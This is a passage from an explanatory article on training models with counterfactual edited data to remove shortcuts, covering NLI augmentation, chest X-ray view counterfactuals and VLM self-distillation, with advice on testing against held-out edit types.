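The effect shows up in a test that adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. Huang and colleagues found that training on the augmented data led to lower accuracy on this test than training on the 1,700 originals alone. In Joshi and He's experiments, accuracy was 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs and 49.6% after training on augmented ones. It also fell from 63.3% to 55.7% on MNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. These examples had no odd phrase attached, so strange wording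 alone does not explain the loss.

The revised pairs also strengthened the link between word overlap and entailment. Models trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on challenge examples in which the two sentences share most of their words but the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis.

### Removing a known shortcut from chest X-rays

Researchers can more easily judge whether training removed a shortcut when they have built the shortcut into the data. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and used the X-ray's view as the shortcut. The view is PA when the beam passes from back to front, usually with the patient standing, and AP when it passes from front to back, often because the patient is too ill to stand.

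The researchers selected training images so that effusion was more common in PA views, at three levels of bias. They then used an image generator to copy each X-ray with the other view, keeping the label the same, as in the rewritten hospital notes. They trained other classifiers on equally large sets made by duplicating images with rare combinations of view and effusion, or by cropping, rotating and otherwise distorting images.

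The table shows the percentage of test images for which changing the view changed the classifier's prediction. This measures how much the classifier relied on the view.

| Effusion rate in training, AP / PA | Biased data only | Rare combinations duplicated | Images distorted | Copies with the other view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 17.9% | 7.0 | 21.4 | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| 3.8% / 39.7% | 25.3 | 30.7 | 26.3 | 10.1 |
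| 0.6% / 81.0% | 59.3 | 46.8 | 65.5 | 11.5 |

Under the strongest bias, training on the copies reduced the rate from 59.3% to 11.5%. On the images with a changed view, the AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.68. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random image with effusion than to one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The higher AUC means the classifier didn't get its low rate by giving every image the same answer.

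On real X-rays, the AUC hardly changed after training on counterfactual pairs, rising from 0.70 to 0.71. The difference in AUC between the two views fell from 0.084 to 0.071, well within the variation between training runs, and at the middle level of bias the difference rose slightly. The evidence that the classifiers stopped relying on the view therefore comes mainly from generated images.

If the same generator had produced both the training copies and the test images, a classifier could have passed the test by learning to ignore that generator's particular changes. According to the detailed account in the appendix, Xing and colleagues used one version of their generator for training and another for testing, although the main text names the test version for both. But both versions adapt a generator first trained on another hospital's X-rays, so they may share some artefacts.

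### Training vision-language models on edited pictures

Training on pairs of original and edited pictures has also improved VLMs, though the pairs account for only part of the gain. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* describes training Qwen3.5-4B, a small VLM, on 2,365 such pairs. The method is a form of distillation, in which a "student" model learns to match the probabilities a "teacher" gives to possible answers. Here the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student that also receives a hint about the answer.

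The student learns to match the teacher on each picture and to match how the teacher's probabilities change between the two. For each possible next word, the second part uses

log *p*(word | original picture) − log *p*(word | edited picture).

Suppose the teacher's unnormalised score for "yellow" is 5 for a yellow banana and 1 for a green one, a difference of 4. If a general preference for "yellow" adds 2 to both scores, the difference is still 4. Comparing the two pictures therefore doesn't teach the student to copy that preference, although matching the teacher on each picture separately still could.

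The table shows the percentage of test pairs with both answers correct and the average score on seven standard benchmarks.

| Training | Both answers correct | Standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 77.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.6 | 77.4 |
| Self-distillation without paired pictures | 60.6 | 79.8 |
| Self-distillation with paired pictures | 65.8 | 81.0 |

Self-distillation alone produced 13 of the 18 points gained on the test pairs, and the paired pictures added the other five. The same editing process produced the 594 test pairs and the training pairs, so some of the five points could reflect familiarity with its edits. That familiarity cannot explain the extra 1.2 points on standard benchmarks, but ordinary questions are a poor test for shortcuts. Le and colleagues also found that adding their generated pairs improved retrieval on ordinary MS-COCO photographs for models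 that match images with captions.

### How to test a model after such training

Once a model has trained on one type of edit, success on that type no longer shows that the shortcut is gone. If Joshi and He had tested their insertion-trained model only on new insertions, they would have seen an improvement and missed the losses on four of the other five types. Testers therefore need to use edit types that were kept out of the training data.

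Howard and colleagues suggest that training on human edits may have worked best for human-written test edits simply because the training and test edits were similar.

For a VLM trained on bananas that one image editor has recoloured, several new tests would help to locate what it learned.

| Test | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|
| Bananas recoloured by an unrelated editor | It depends on traces of the first editor |
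| Yellow bananas reproduced by the first editor | It treats those traces as a sign of an unusual colour |
| Recoloured strawberries | It learned about bananas only |
| Dogs with five legs | It learned to check colour but not number |
| Photographs of real green bananas | What it learned doesn't carry over to real pictures |

The second row is the reason to put regenerated factual pictures in the training data too, as Wang and colleagues did in their tests.

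A failure on a held-out type of edit can also mean that the model lacks a skill, such as counting. Testing the model before and after training shows whether the failure is new, and comparing it with a second model trained on the same amount of ordinary data shows whether the edits made the difference. The held-out type is also worth checking for overlap with the training types, because a model trained on phrase replacements has probably seen many changes that also count as word replacements.

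An original and its edited version must both be in the training set or both be in the test set. If a photograph of a yellow banana is in the training set and its green version is in the test set, the model may recognise the photograph, even if the type of edit is new. Xing and colleagues used a stricter rule, splitting their X-rays by patient, because two images of the same person can be nearly as similar as an original and its edit.
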